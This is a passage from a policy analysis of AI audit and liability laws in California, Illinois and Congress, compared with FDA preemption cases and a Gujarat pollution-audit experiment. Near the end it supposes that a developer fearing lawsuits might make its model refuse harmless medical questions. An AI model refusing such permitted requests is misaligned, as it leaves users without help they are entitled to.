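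AB 1405 makes any violation of its rules grounds for removing an auditor from the registry and referring the case to the attorney general. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

The agency must write separate procedures for suspending or ending the status of independent verification organizations. These must take account of conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Harm from a model that the organization approved had been a ground for removal in the bill since March 2025, but the amendments of June 2026 took it out.

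AB 1405's rules on auditor independence are also looser than those in an earlier version of the bill, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

More importantly, neither law provides for back-checks, in which someone repeats a sample of the auditor's tests. The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint, but a weak test could easily go unnoticed if both the auditor and the developer are happy with it.

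### Why pay for an audit without a shield?

An audit may still help a developer in court. Suppose that passing one reduces a developer's expected damages by a share k, because some juries find it persuasive, and that juries can't tell a careful test from a weak one. If the developer in the worked example is liable for the dangers its audit misses, it chooses the careful test only if

F < (1 − k) · r · min(h, y)

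where F is again the cost of the fix, r the chance of an accident, h the harm and y the developer's assets. With a full shield, k is 1 and no developer chooses the careful test. But a developer that can pay the whole $50 billion chooses it as long as passing reduces its damages by less than 88%. A developer with $10 billion in assets does so if the reduction is below 40%.

Treating an audit as evidence is therefore much safer than treating it as a shield against lawsuits, at least when the developer is rich. It's safer still if the victim's lawyers can show the jury that a test was weak. But it gives developers a smaller reward for passing, so fewer may want to be audited.

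A developer might have other reasons to seek an audit. The Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers could be enough of an incentive. The Business Software Alliance feared that audits would become expected in practice. SB 813 creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard, but a victim's lawyers might still mention a missing audit alongside other evidence of carelessness. Developers may also need an auditor to satisfy another law, such as the one Illinois passed in 2026. Anthropic supported SB 813 as a way to "check the homework" of AI developers, but it also wants the law to require independent evaluation, according to the Assembly committee.

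One good reason to make audits compulsory is that a developer that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary audit, and one that receives a bad result can keep it private. AB 1405 requires the auditor to list the deficiencies it found, the matters it didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. But the auditor gives this report to the developer, and neither law requires anybody to publish it. The public is therefore most likely to see the reports that make a model look safe. The original bill would have made certifiers send the legislature their combined results every year. Under the final version, independent verification organizations only have to report on matters such as their methods and funding.

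The auditor must also keep its records for ten years, which makes a poor audit harder to hide. But a victim's lawyers might be able to obtain those records, and this gives a developer worried about lawsuits another reason not to ask for an audit.

Finally, the developer can pay the auditor. SB 813 allows an independent verification organization to charge market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An auditor may also depend on the developer for access to its models. When METR investigated the role of OpenAI's models in a 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided this access for free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A small auditor would struggle to do such work without the developer's help.

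### Other states

Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October 2025 that Fathom was also looking for legislators in other states to introduce certification bills with some legal immunity. Virginia's governor approved a framework for independent verification organizations in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), and it took effect that July. When TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed SB 813, it pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and argued that developers could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices".

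## Illinois in 2026: a shield for published reports and a duty to be audited

While California was removing the liability shield from SB 813, the Illinois Senate was considering two opposing bills. SB 3444 would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they published two documents. SB 3261 would have required them to hire an auditor every year, without giving them any protection from lawsuits. Illinois enacted a third bill, SB 315, which requires an annual audit and does not change the right to sue.

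### Two documents in exchange for a shield

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on February 4, 2026. The bill concerns "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

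A developer would not be liable for such harm if it met three conditions. It must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published and followed a safety and security protocol before releasing the model. It must also have published a transparency report when it released the model.

The bill lists the topics the protocol must cover, such as testing, safeguards and cybersecurity, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer would have to give "an illustrative summary of the potential actions" it might take if a model crossed a danger threshold, so it wouldn't have to commit to any action. It would also have to say whether it planned to use outside testers, but it wouldn't have to use them.

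The transparency report would summarize the developer's test results and the steps it took to address any risks it identified. Nobody else would have to check the report. The developer could redact trade secrets and sensitive security information without giving a reason.

SB 3444 bans false statements in only one document, a certification to the state's attorney general that the developer has signed a testing agreement with a federal agency. A developer that lied in its transparency report might still lose the shield, because a court could decide that a false summary of the results doesn't count as a summary. But an accurate report of a weak test would satisfy the bill.

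Some developers could qualify for the shield without meeting these requirements. A new model would need neither document if the developer didn't reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the requirements adopted under the EU AI Act's provision on codes of practice, or by signing the federal testing agreement. The federal route is better than self-reporting because it brings in an outside evaluator and lets the government release information about the results. But the developer would keep its shield even if the results were bad, as long as it hadn't acted recklessly.

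Recklessness generally means disregarding a known serious risk. A developer that found a danger and released the model anyway might therefore lose the shield, while one that ran a weak test and found nothing would probably keep it. This is close to the rule in the worked example where developers paid only for known dangers and none wanted to test. SB 3444 is somewhat better, because the developer has to describe some testing and a court might treat deliberate ignorance as reckless. But a shielded developer would still save money by choosing a weak test over a careful one, as in the example.

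The threshold also has the strange effect of making it harder to sue over greater harm. If a model acting on its own did $900 million of damage, the victims could sue for negligence, but at $1.1 billion they would have to show that the developer was at least reckless. Lawsuits deter poorly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay, but the largest developers could pay far more than $1 billion.

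### What OpenAI and Anthropic supported

OpenAI backed SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* called this a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, and reported that critics found the measure unusually permissive.

The bill would appeal to developers because it would remove the risk of an enormous, unpredictable verdict over an accident they had not caused recklessly. A developer that complied with another state's similar safety law would also automatically comply with this one, which would reduce the burden of following different rules in different states. The shield would end once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, so supporters could present it as temporary. None of these is a reason to let a company keep the shield after a careless evaluation.

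Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would require large developers to write a safety plan that, if successful, would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and would bar them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Every year, an auditor would check whether the developer had followed its plan and report any part of the plan that was too unclear to check, any unreasonable redactions, and any statements that might be false or misleading. The attorney general could read the unredacted report and seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

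Both bills went to the Senate's panel on AI and social media on February 18. The Senate extended the deadline for SB 3444 three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which records no vote on the bill. The legislature passed SB 315 on May 29, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*. The technology industry lobbied hard against SB 315, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

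### The audit that Illinois enacted

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the date as July 7. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped from the law during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU center.

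The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Each developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model.

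The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties and with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The law doesn't explicitly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test the model.

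The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the developer's tests were good enough or whether the model is safe.

Only the developer and the auditor are sure to see the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for access, the developer may still make the same redactions. The law exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them. But unlike SB 3261,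 the law doesn't give officials a clear right to obtain them.

Employees provide another check on what developers report. The law bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who knew that a developer had cut a week of testing to an afternoon might tell the state, even if an auditor had missed it.

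The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These amounts are small for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and far below the $336 million needed to deter a developer from choosing a weak test in the worked example. Choosing a weak test also doesn't necessarily violate SB 315, since the developer's framework may allow it.

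SB 315 doesn't create a new right to sue, but its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A victim can still sue for negligence and could use a critical audit as evidence. For a rich developer, the risk of such a lawsuit could matter much more than the fine, but it gives the developer another reason to want an audit that finds nothing wrong.

### Grading a developer on its own promises

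Suppose one developer commits in its framework to having outside experts spend four weeks trying to make each new model help with a biological weapon. A rival commits only to "appropriate testing". The first developer stops after three weeks, and the rival stops after one. An auditor would have to report the first developer for a deviation if the missing week was material, but would find it hard to fault the rival. The first developer could therefore get a worse audit despite testing its model for three times as long.

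A developer that expects such audits has a reason to promise less. If b is what a specific promise is worth to it in trust from customers or governments, v the chance that it will break the promise, and c the cost of getting caught, the promise is worth making only if

b > vc

A larger fine raises c, which makes developers more likely to keep their promises but less willing to make precise ones. Better auditors have the same effect because they are more likely to discover broken promises.

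SB 315 limits this problem a little. The framework must cover ten topics, including outside testing and the risks of using models inside the company, so a developer can't leave out a difficult one. The developer must also explain how the framework incorporates national and international standards. But the law requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic, and a vague description may be enough. A developer can also weaken a promise it no longer wants to keep, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

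There is still a good case for starting with a developer's own promises. Developers know more about their models than legislators do, and a detailed testing rule could soon become outdated. Audits also make published promises more believable, which rewards developers that make demanding ones. If customers, journalists and courts compare frameworks and punish vague ones, this reward, b, may be large enough to outweigh the risk of getting caught breaking a promise. This seems more plausible for large business customers than for the public.

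SB 3261 dealt with vagueness more directly by having the auditor point out promises that nobody could check. It also set a standard, "unreasonable catastrophic risk", that a developer could not change by rewriting its plan. But the bill didn't require the auditor to judge the plan against that standard. The attorney general would have had to prove in court, without an expert report on the question, that a risk was unreasonable, and could have won a fine of at most $1 million.

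### Two kinds of audit in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

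Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on July 23. One of them, the California Democrat Scott Peters, said it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The House referred the bill to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September the bill had not passed the House, and none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

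The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains both kinds of audit. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. This audit is much like the Illinois one, except that the Commerce Department would first set minimum requirements for frameworks. A developer that had spent at least $10 billion, and had revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the department to report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

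| Bill | What an outsider must check | Officials who can see the full report | Maximum fine on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Nothing | No audit report | None stated |
| SB 3261 | Whether the developer followed its plan, and whether the plan was clear enough to check | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| SB 315 (law) | Whether the developer followed the law and its own framework | No clear right | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
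| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The above, and whether the precautions are adequate | Commerce Department and US attorney general | $1 million per violation per day |

The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This prevents a developer from passing by promising little, but it could still be too lenient. The dangerous model in the worked example carries $5 billion of expected harm, which a $0.6 billion fix would remove. If the model's benefits were worth $20 billion, it would seem to pass without the fix. A negligence court would instead ask whether the fix was worth its cost. The Commerce Department could perhaps close this gap in its detailed rules for assessments.

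The verifier would have good reasons to report problems. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back a bad one. It could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution. The department could also back-check earlier findings by ordering another assessment to "reproduce or validate" them. The bill doesn't require regular back-checks, however, so how well they deterred weak assessments would depend on how often the department ordered them.

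But the bill would protect the verifier from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier could lose its license but would not have to compensate the victims.

The bill gives developers less reason to act on a bad report. A developer would have to publish the report with redactions and tell the department how it intended to respond, and the verifier would say whether the response was adequate. But the bill sets no fine for inadequate precautions or for rejecting the verifier's advice. The department could write rules requiring some corrections. If danger was imminent, the commerce secretary could also restrict or suspend the model, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying.

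The ordinary fines are still much larger than those in Illinois, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, slightly more than the fine needed to deter a weak test in the worked example. A developer would face fines on this scale for refusing to hire a verifier or denying it access, but not for getting a bad report after cooperating fully.

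The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 and the California and New York laws among the act's targets. Illinois could therefore lose its audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

Private lawsuits would probably survive. The bill doesn't shield developers from liability, and it preserves "generally applicable laws" that don't target developers, which should include ordinary negligence law. A developer might still argue that a state court can't hold it negligent for failing to commission an audit or publish a test result, because only the federal government could regulate those subjects. But it could not defeat a claim just by showing that its verifier had found its precautions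 adequate.

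## Drugs and medical devices: when official approval defeats a lawsuit

American courts have spent decades deciding how much a regulator's approval should protect a company from lawsuits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs and some of the riskiest medical devices before anyone may sell them. Patients can't bring most lawsuits over the safety of a device that the FDA approved after a full review, but they can usually still sue over inadequate warnings on a drug's label, even if the FDA approved that label.

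### Compliance as evidence of care

In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs pulling them had no working radios, so the crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

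Obeying a safety regulation is likewise only evidence of care. Under Section 4 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, a product that complies with a safety regulation may still be defective, although one that violates it is defective with respect to the risk the regulation addresses. A company that knows about a danger the regulator missed therefore still has a reason to fix it.

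Legislatures can give compliance more weight. A state can create a regulatory compliance defense, under which meeting the standard defeats the claim. Congress can also preempt, or displace, state law, including the right to sue.

### Riegel v. Medtronic: approval as a shield

In 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor inserted a balloon catheter made by Medtronic into a diseased artery near his heart. The label said not to use the catheter in heavily calcified arteries like Riegel's, and not to inflate it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture.

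In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that the FDA had set federal requirements for Medtronic's catheter by approving it, and that a jury verdict against the design would amount to a different state requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* gives the vote as 8 to 1 and lists strict liability and negligent design, testing and labeling among the claims the ruling blocks.

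The majority also argued that the FDA is better able than a jury to weigh a device's benefits against its risks, because a jury sees the patient whom the device injured but not the patients it helped. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application, and it may approve a very risky device if the alternatives are worse. It once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the patients survived.

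This protection covers only devices that went through full review. Most new high-risk devices reach the market by a shorter route called 510(k), in which the FDA checks whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In 2005, the FDA authorized 3,148 devices by this route and gave full approval to only 32. The Court held in 1996 that 510(k) clearance doesn't block ordinary design claims, because that review tests for equivalence, not safety.

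A device maker has a strong reason to satisfy the FDA before approval, but less reason to improve the device afterwards. If Medtronic learned that its approved catheter burst too often, it could keep the design without owing injured patients anything. It would need the FDA's permission to change the design, and the threat of lawsuits would have given it another reason to ask.

The maker must also report deaths, serious injuries and new studies to the FDA, which can withdraw approval. Patients can still sue under state law if the maker broke a federal rule and the state imposes the same duty. But federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether patients can sue a maker for failing to report incidents to the FDA, and where they can't, only the government can punish that failure.

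*Riegel* is weaker evidence for such protection from lawsuits than the lopsided vote suggests. The majority said the wording of the law decided the case. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed about the wording but found no sign that Congress had thought lawsuits were holding back medical devices. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that Congress passed the law after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured many women. She thought it strange to read a law meant to protect patients as taking away their right to sue.

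### Wyeth v. Levine: approval as a minimum

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine and received Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. A physician assistant injected it directly into her vein, a method known as IV push. Some of the drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors had to amputate her forearm.

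Clinicians could have avoided almost all of this risk by giving the drug through a drip. The label warned about gangrene but not specifically about IV push. The judge told the jury that it could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA rules, but that complying didn't prove the warnings were adequate. The jury awarded $7.4 million, which the court reduced because Levine had already settled with the clinic.

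Wyeth argued that it couldn't have changed a label that the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3, because an FDA regulation lets a drug maker strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. To block the state-law claim, Wyeth needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, and it had none. The trial judge had found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given more than passing attention to the choice between IV push and IV drip.

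The Court also relied on a difference between the statutes. Congress put a preemption clause in the law on devices but never wrote one for prescription drugs, although it knew that patients were suing drug makers.

The ruling gives drug makers a reason to investigate as well as to warn. Wyeth learned of the first amputation in 1967, told the FDA, and worked with it to change the label. Levine's lawyers presented evidence of at least 20 such amputations before hers. The FDA's rules count a new analysis of old data as new information, so the Court said Wyeth could have analyzed the growing number of cases and added a stronger warning. A drug maker therefore can't defend itself by saying it never analyzed its own injury reports.

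The majority said lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and encourage makers to disclose risks promptly. The FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and the makers knew more about them than the FDA did, especially once patients were using them. The FDA later required a stronger label for Phenergan, which the Pink Sheet reported in *FDA Bolsters Warning On Phenergan Labeling At Urging Of Plaintiff's Attorney*. This is a good example of a lawsuit improving safety information, though the change came decades after the first injury.

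### Merck v. Albrecht: a defense that depends on candor

The Court had left open what counts as clear evidence, and it answered in a case about Fosamax, a Merck drug that prevents fractures caused by osteoporosis. Fosamax slows the breakdown of old bone, which may also stop small cracks from healing. Merck's scientists worried about this in 1990 and 1991, and Merck told the FDA about the theoretical risk when it applied for approval. The first label, in 1995, didn't mention the risk.

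Doctors then began reporting that long-term users were breaking their thigh bones with little or no force. One doctor told Merck that hospital staff had started calling the injury the "Fosamax Fracture". In 2008, Merck asked the FDA for permission to add a warning that referred to "stress fractures". The FDA allowed a mention of thigh fractures among the drug's adverse reactions but rejected the longer warning. It invited Merck to apply again, but Merck withdrew the application. By the time the FDA ordered a warning about these unusual fractures in 2011, hundreds of users had suffered them.

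The U.S. Supreme Court's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019) set two conditions for the defense. The maker must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA told the maker it would not approve that warning. A judge decides whether the maker has met these conditions. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

The first condition gives makers a reason to be candid, because a maker that keeps bad results from the FDA can't use the FDA's decision in court. A maker can also lose this defense because it didn't yet have the data the FDA wanted, as a case about the diabetes drug Avandia shows. GSK, the drug's maker, asked to add a warning about heart risks, and the FDA replied that it needed more data and analysis. GSK said it didn't have the requested data until later. The Third Circuit's *In re Fosamax* (2024) explains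 that GSK's defense failed in 2019 because the FDA must have had all the information it considered necessary when it rejected the warning, so no one had to prove that GSK had hidden anything.

The second condition weakens the reward for candor. In *In re Fosamax*, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that Merck had fully informed the FDA by sending it articles, safety updates and an analysis showing a statistically significant association with the fractures. But the FDA's rejection letter was ambiguous. The agency might have doubted the science or objected only to the term "stress fractures", which suggests a minor injury. The court called it a close case and ruled against Merck because the law presumes that Congress didn't mean to displace state lawsuits.

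The Fosamax preemption ruling revived 1,046 cases, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (Mealey's, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling on June 16, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won't Get Renewed High Court Look*, 2025).

The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, called the Third Circuit's ruling "yet another detour". Merck argued that it had asked for a warning, the FDA had refused, and it could satisfy state law only by using a label the FDA had rejected. This is a serious objection, since a company that tells the regulator everything and still loses may doubt that disclosure helped it. But Merck could have applied again with different wording. If an unclear refusal were enough to defeat a lawsuit, a maker could propose a badly worded warning, accept the rejection and remain protected from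 liability.

Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Albrecht*, suggested a looser test. Since 2007, the FDA has had a duty to initiate a label change if it learns of new information that it thinks belongs on the label. Alito argued that if the FDA considers a risk and does nothing, it has presumably decided against a warning. Under that test, a maker could benefit from the FDA's silence even if somebody else had reported the danger, so the maker would have less reason to report it.

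### Lies to the regulator: Buckman and Michigan

If approval protects a company, patients may want to prove that it got the approval by lying. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Company v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) greatly limited their ability to do so. Patients said that screws implanted in their spines had injured them. They sued a consultant that had helped the manufacturer get the screws through the 510(k) process, alleging that it had misled the FDA about the screws' intended use.

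The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that private fraud claims "inevitably conflict" with the FDA's own responsibility to police fraud, a point that Bexis (2018), a defense-side blogger, emphasizes. The Court also worried that companies afraid of state lawsuits would send the FDA information it neither needed nor wanted, which would slow its reviews.

Under *Buckman*, a patient can still bring an ordinary claim that a drug's label was inadequate, and evidence that the maker hid a study may help prove that claim. The ruling matters most when approval would otherwise defeat the claim, because the patient then has no remedy even if the maker deceived the regulator.

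Under a law Michigan passed in 1995, a drug was not legally defective if the FDA had approved the drug and its label and the maker had complied with the approval. The law made an exception for bribery and another for makers that had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information the FDA required, if the truth would have kept the drug off the market.

After *Buckman*, it was unclear whether patients could use the fraud exception. One federal appeals court held in 2004 that they could do so only if the federal government had found fraud. Another disagreed in 2006, in a case brought by Michigan users of the diabetes drug Rezulin. The Supreme Court split 4 to 4 in that case in 2008, leaving the question unresolved. The Justice Department's *Warner Lambert Co LLC v Kent Amicus Merits*, a brief in the same case, notes that the FDA has its own policy for dealing with false statements and that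 anyone can petition it to act, though a petition doesn't compensate a patient. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023.

The worked example can show how much depends on who may prove fraud. Suppose that the developer knows its model is dangerous and that reporting this would force it to pay for the fix. If it hides the result, it is immune from lawsuits after an accident unless the victims prove the concealment. If they succeed with probability g, the developer reports the danger only if

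F < g · r · min(h, y)

where F is again the cost of the fix, r the chance of an accident, h the harm and y the developer's assets. A developer that can pay the whole $50 billion reports the danger if g is above 12%. One with $10 billion needs g to be above 60%. One with $5 billion hides the danger even if the victims are sure to find out.

Requiring the government to find fraud first would probably make g very small, because victims would have to wait for an agency that may not know it was deceived. Michigan's exception also punished only intentional concealment, so it gave a maker no reason to run a study that might produce bad news. The rule in *Albrecht* is better on both points, because the maker has to prove that it fully informed the FDA, and a missing study can count against the maker.

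### What happens when liability disappears?

Michigan removed most liability for approved drugs for more than 25 years, but comparing drug injuries there with those in Ohio would reveal little about what national immunity would do. Only about 3% of Americans live in Michigan, and a drug maker sells the same product with the same label across the country, so immunity in that one state would hardly change how it tested its drugs.

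Vaccines provide a better test. In 1988, a federal program began compensating people injured by vaccines, which greatly reduced lawsuits against manufacturers. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) found evidence that the program lowered vaccine prices without making vaccines less safe. This supports the view that lawsuits add little when a capable regulator already checks a product. But the program pays injured people from a fund, whereas *Riegel* left many patients without compensation.

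Liability can also discourage innovation. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) found that when lawsuits over failed jaw implants spread to material suppliers around 1990, large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Patenting of implants then fell sharply compared with patenting of other medical devices. This is good evidence that liability can be too broad, but it doesn't show that the maker of a finished product should be immune, because these suppliers had only made a raw material.

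None of these comparisons measures whether companies report more or fewer bad results once approval protects them, which is the most important effect for the argument about flattering evaluations. The majority in *Wyeth* claimed that lawsuits encourage disclosure, but it relied on reasoning and the FDA's past views and did not compare reporting rates.

### Would the defense work for a private AI auditor?

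The best argument for letting approval defeat a lawsuit is that experts have already weighed the risks and benefits. The Justice Department's *Riegel v Medtronic Inc Amicus Merits* describes what a device maker must give the FDA, including details of its manufacturing methods and samples on request. The FDA can also ask for more information and consult outside experts, and it keeps the device off the market if it isn't satisfied. For the same argument to apply to AI, an auditor would need similar information and powers.

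A private auditor usually has much less power than the FDA. The auditors that Illinois's SB 315 requires, for example, can't stop a release, and they largely check a developer against its own promises. By the reasoning in *Riegel*, passing such an audit should protect a developer from lawsuits even less than 510(k) clearance protects a device maker, since that clearance at least involves comparing the product with an existing one.

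An approved device also stays largely the same, because its maker needs permission for any change that affects safety. But AI developers often update their models or connect them to new tools. A certificate could justify a defense only for the version the auditor examined, used in the way the auditor considered. Even a certifier with a duty to withdraw outdated certificates, as in the original SB 813, might not notice a change until after an accident.

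Supporters of the defense also want consistency, because a company can plan better under one national standard than when it faces different juries in 50 states. Drug makers get that consistency because a single agency approves every label. If private auditors each apply their own standards, the same model might pass with one and fail with another. If passing an audit were a defense, the outcome of a lawsuit would then depend on which auditor the developer had picked.

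The argument about excessive warnings applies better to AI. Under FDA rules, drug labels rank risks so that minor ones don't hide serious ones, and exclude speculative risks that might scare patients away from a useful drug. Similarly, a developer afraid of lawsuits might make its model refuse harmless medical questions. Jurors who see only the injured user may not think about the people the model helped. But a developer can already present an auditor's analysis of these benefits as evidence of reasonable care, so it doesn't need immunity to make this argument.

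If a legislature still wanted to offer a defense, it could borrow the conditions in *Albrecht*. A developer would have to prove that it gave the auditor every important result, including the bad ones, and that the auditor specifically examined the danger that later caused harm and found the precautions adequate. Developers might respond by giving auditors too many documents, as the Supreme Court feared in *Buckman*, so the law should require them to point out the worst results.

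*Buckman* itself should be less of an obstacle for a state that licenses private auditors. The Court left fraud to the FDA because the FDA can investigate and punish it. Private auditors lack that power, so a state could probably let victims prove that a developer had deceived its auditor. The law is less clear for verifiers licensed by the federal government, as under the proposed FRONTIER Act. A developer accused of lying to one of them could argue that only the federal government may punish the lie.

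## Who chooses and pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and audits of AI developers

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose a customer. If an auditor would rather find nothing for this reason, an AI developer doesn't have to deceive it to pass. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists measured how much this arrangement distorts audits of factory pollution, and what changed when someone else chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work.

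### Gujarat's ordinary audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler fumes, and reports the results.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, despite safeguards that looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications, a firm couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit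 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors had presumably skipped some of the measurements and invented the figures.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories, most of them textile makers, around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of the factories in a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

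Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then did back-checks, making unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original visit.

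In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table gives the results for eight pollutants, calculated from the paper's estimates.

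| Share of readings above the legal limit | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Found by back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
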